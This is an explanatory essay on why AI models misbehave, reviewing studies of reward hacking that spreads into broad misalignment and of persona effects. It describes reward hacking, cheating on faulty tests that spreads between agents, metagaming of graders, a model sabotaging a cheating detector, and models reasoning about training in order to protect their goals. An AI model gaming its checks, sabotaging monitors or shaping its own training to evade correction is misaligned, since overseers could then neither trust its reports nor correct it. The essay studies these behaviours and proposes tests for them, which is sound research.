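Anthropic reported a similar effect in November 2025 with training closer to what it uses for its products. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises the experiment. Anthropic started with a pretrained model and went on to train it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Some models discovered reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Those models then misbehaved in unrelated settings. For example, when working on a safety research project's code, one sometimes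 tried to sabotage the part meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but not when it acted as an agent.

Anthropic largely prevented this spread by adding one line to the training instructions that told the model reward hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's hypothesis that the model had learned from its original training text that cheating and misalignment go together. On this hypothesis, calling the cheating acceptable broke that link.

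mbgsec objects that a remedy which depends on the wording of a prompt is no remedy. That is a fair engineering complaint, but the result is still informative about causes. The model earned its reward by cheating in both cases, so a rewarded habit of cheating doesn't explain why one version became malicious and the other did not.

The instrumental goal of getting high scores explains part of how Anthropic's models behaved. A model with that goal would have reason to sabotage a cheating detector, and less reason if cheating were allowed. But the models also cooperated with malicious users, which would not raise their scores. Selection among systems played no part in the difference in behaviour, because the researchers compared training methods and did not develop new models from the most successful ones.

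The best explanation so far for why rewarding a model for cheating can make it broadly malicious is that the model learned from human text to associate cheating with malice. Researchers could test this by removing passages that connect the two from a model's original training text, then rewarding the model for cheating. If it still became broadly malicious, the association could not be the main cause. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have released their code and some of their trained models, which makes follow-up experiments easier.

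### A character instead of a supergoal

Many researchers think narrow training has these broad effects because it changes the character, or persona, that a model plays. To predict the words of doctors, swindlers and fictional villains, a model has to infer what sort of person is speaking and what else that person would say. Later training leads it to play a helpful assistant most of the time. Rewarding that assistant for cheating makes it more like the characters who cheat in human writing, so it also takes on their other traits.

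In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow training that made it misaligned. They identified a pattern that was normally strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Boosting the pattern in an ordinary model made its answers harmful, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced the harm. Like the experiments that switched neurons on and off in mice, this is direct evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred good examples also restored its good behaviour.

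A persona's traits appear together because they appeared together in human writing, and no trait has to serve another. A subgoal, by contrast, lapses once it stops serving its supergoal. A model playing a villain may therefore give cruel advice that gains it nothing, whereas a model that cared only about reward would be cruel only when cruelty increased its reward. The same network can be kind in one conversation and cruel in another without having a goal that both behaviors serve.

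The distinction between a persona and a lasting supergoal may matter less if the persona is good at planning. A model that convincingly played a ruthless schemer would pursue the schemer's goals, at least while it stayed in character. To tell the two apart, researchers could reward kindness in one kind of task and measure it in others. A change of persona should make the model kinder in every task, but a model pursuing reward should become kinder only where kindness is rewarded.

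### Models that reason about their own training

Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, have seen reasoning that looks more like the protection of a goal. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The model occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make it more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent to be when deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training or future models, and Højmark and Newman had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

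The researchers are concerned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training left its goals alone, and then pursue them afterwards. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting.

One possible explanation is that the models had an instrumental goal, since Bostrom predicted that agents with almost any final goal would try to preserve it. Another is that they may have been imitating what people have written about AI systems that resist training, of which there is a good deal. Anthropic's 2025 paper, as mbgsec quotes it, reports evidence that earlier alignment research influenced its models' behaviour in some tests.

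Højmark and Newman favour an explanation closer to a rewarded habit. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for working out what the grader will score highly, a behaviour researchers call metagaming. Their best guess is that reasoning about the grader developed into reasoning about the effects of training. OpenAI observed that a model was metagaming in elaborate ways by the end of training to improve its capabilities. Such reasoning can be mistaken. A model may correctly recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet still conclude that following them will earn the reward.

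Comparing GLM-5.3 with its predecessor would help separate imitation from habit. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai fine-tuned GLM-5.3 with the recipe it had used for GLM-5.2, but on a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks. If both models learned from the same original text but only GLM-5.3 reasons this way, that text alone can't explain it. Researchers could test for an instrumental goal by convincing the model that a conversation will not be used for training. The model's actions should change if it had been choosing them to influence later training, whereas a habit would probably continue. Selection would matter if developers preferred versions that reasoned this way, perhaps because those versions did better in tests.

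*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes similar reasoning during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes went ahead after considering what training might reinforce. In other cases it asked for its outputs to be left out of training, or for an attempt to receive a negative reward. A model whose only goal was reward would have little reason to ask for a negative one. The request would make sense for a model protecting another goal, but also for one imitating a conscientious person.

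### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents knew about their teammates and measured how often they broke a rule. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent received a programming task with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed the agent to stop and report the problem. The table gives results from several experiments for gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most.

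| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The agents' networks did not change during the experiments, so neither new habits formed through training nor selection among systems could have caused the cheating to spread. It spread because of what the agents read, though earlier training may have given them a habit of doing whatever passes a test. When agents working alone read one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they saw neither that sentence nor any teammate's work.

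An agent that wanted its work accepted would also respond to that sentence. But a third of agents copied a cheat after learning that the reviewer had rejected it, which such an agent would have little reason to do. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat also shows the agent a method that works. The agents may also be imitating people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so.

Responding to teammates also led agents to follow the rules. In one experiment, agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning from an honest teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Sensitivity to what teammates do and say can therefore produce both good and bad conduct, much as group loyalty does in people, without any supergoal behind it.

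The tendency to cheat did not always last. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. If the agents had acquired a lasting goal of passing tests by any means, more of them should have cheated again.

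Not every model copies cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied or removed the cheat. Training may explain the difference between models, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

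Cheating and attempts to stop it can also arise in the same group of agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of results. Some began submitting fake proofs, and others learned the method from the library. According to tbreak, about 24 per cent of the agents warned their peers, audited the fakes or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

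Observations like these can't show how much of the spread is due to influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that agents in one recent incident may have found one another's suggestions because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw.

Researchers could separate the remaining explanations by giving every agent the same example of a cheat and telling half of them that only hidden tests, which the cheat would fail, decide whether their work is accepted. Agents that cheat to get their work accepted should then stop, but agents that copy their teammates or pass visible tests out of habit may not. Repeating the experiment with versions of one model saved before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the habit came from the model's rewards or from what it had already learned from human writing.
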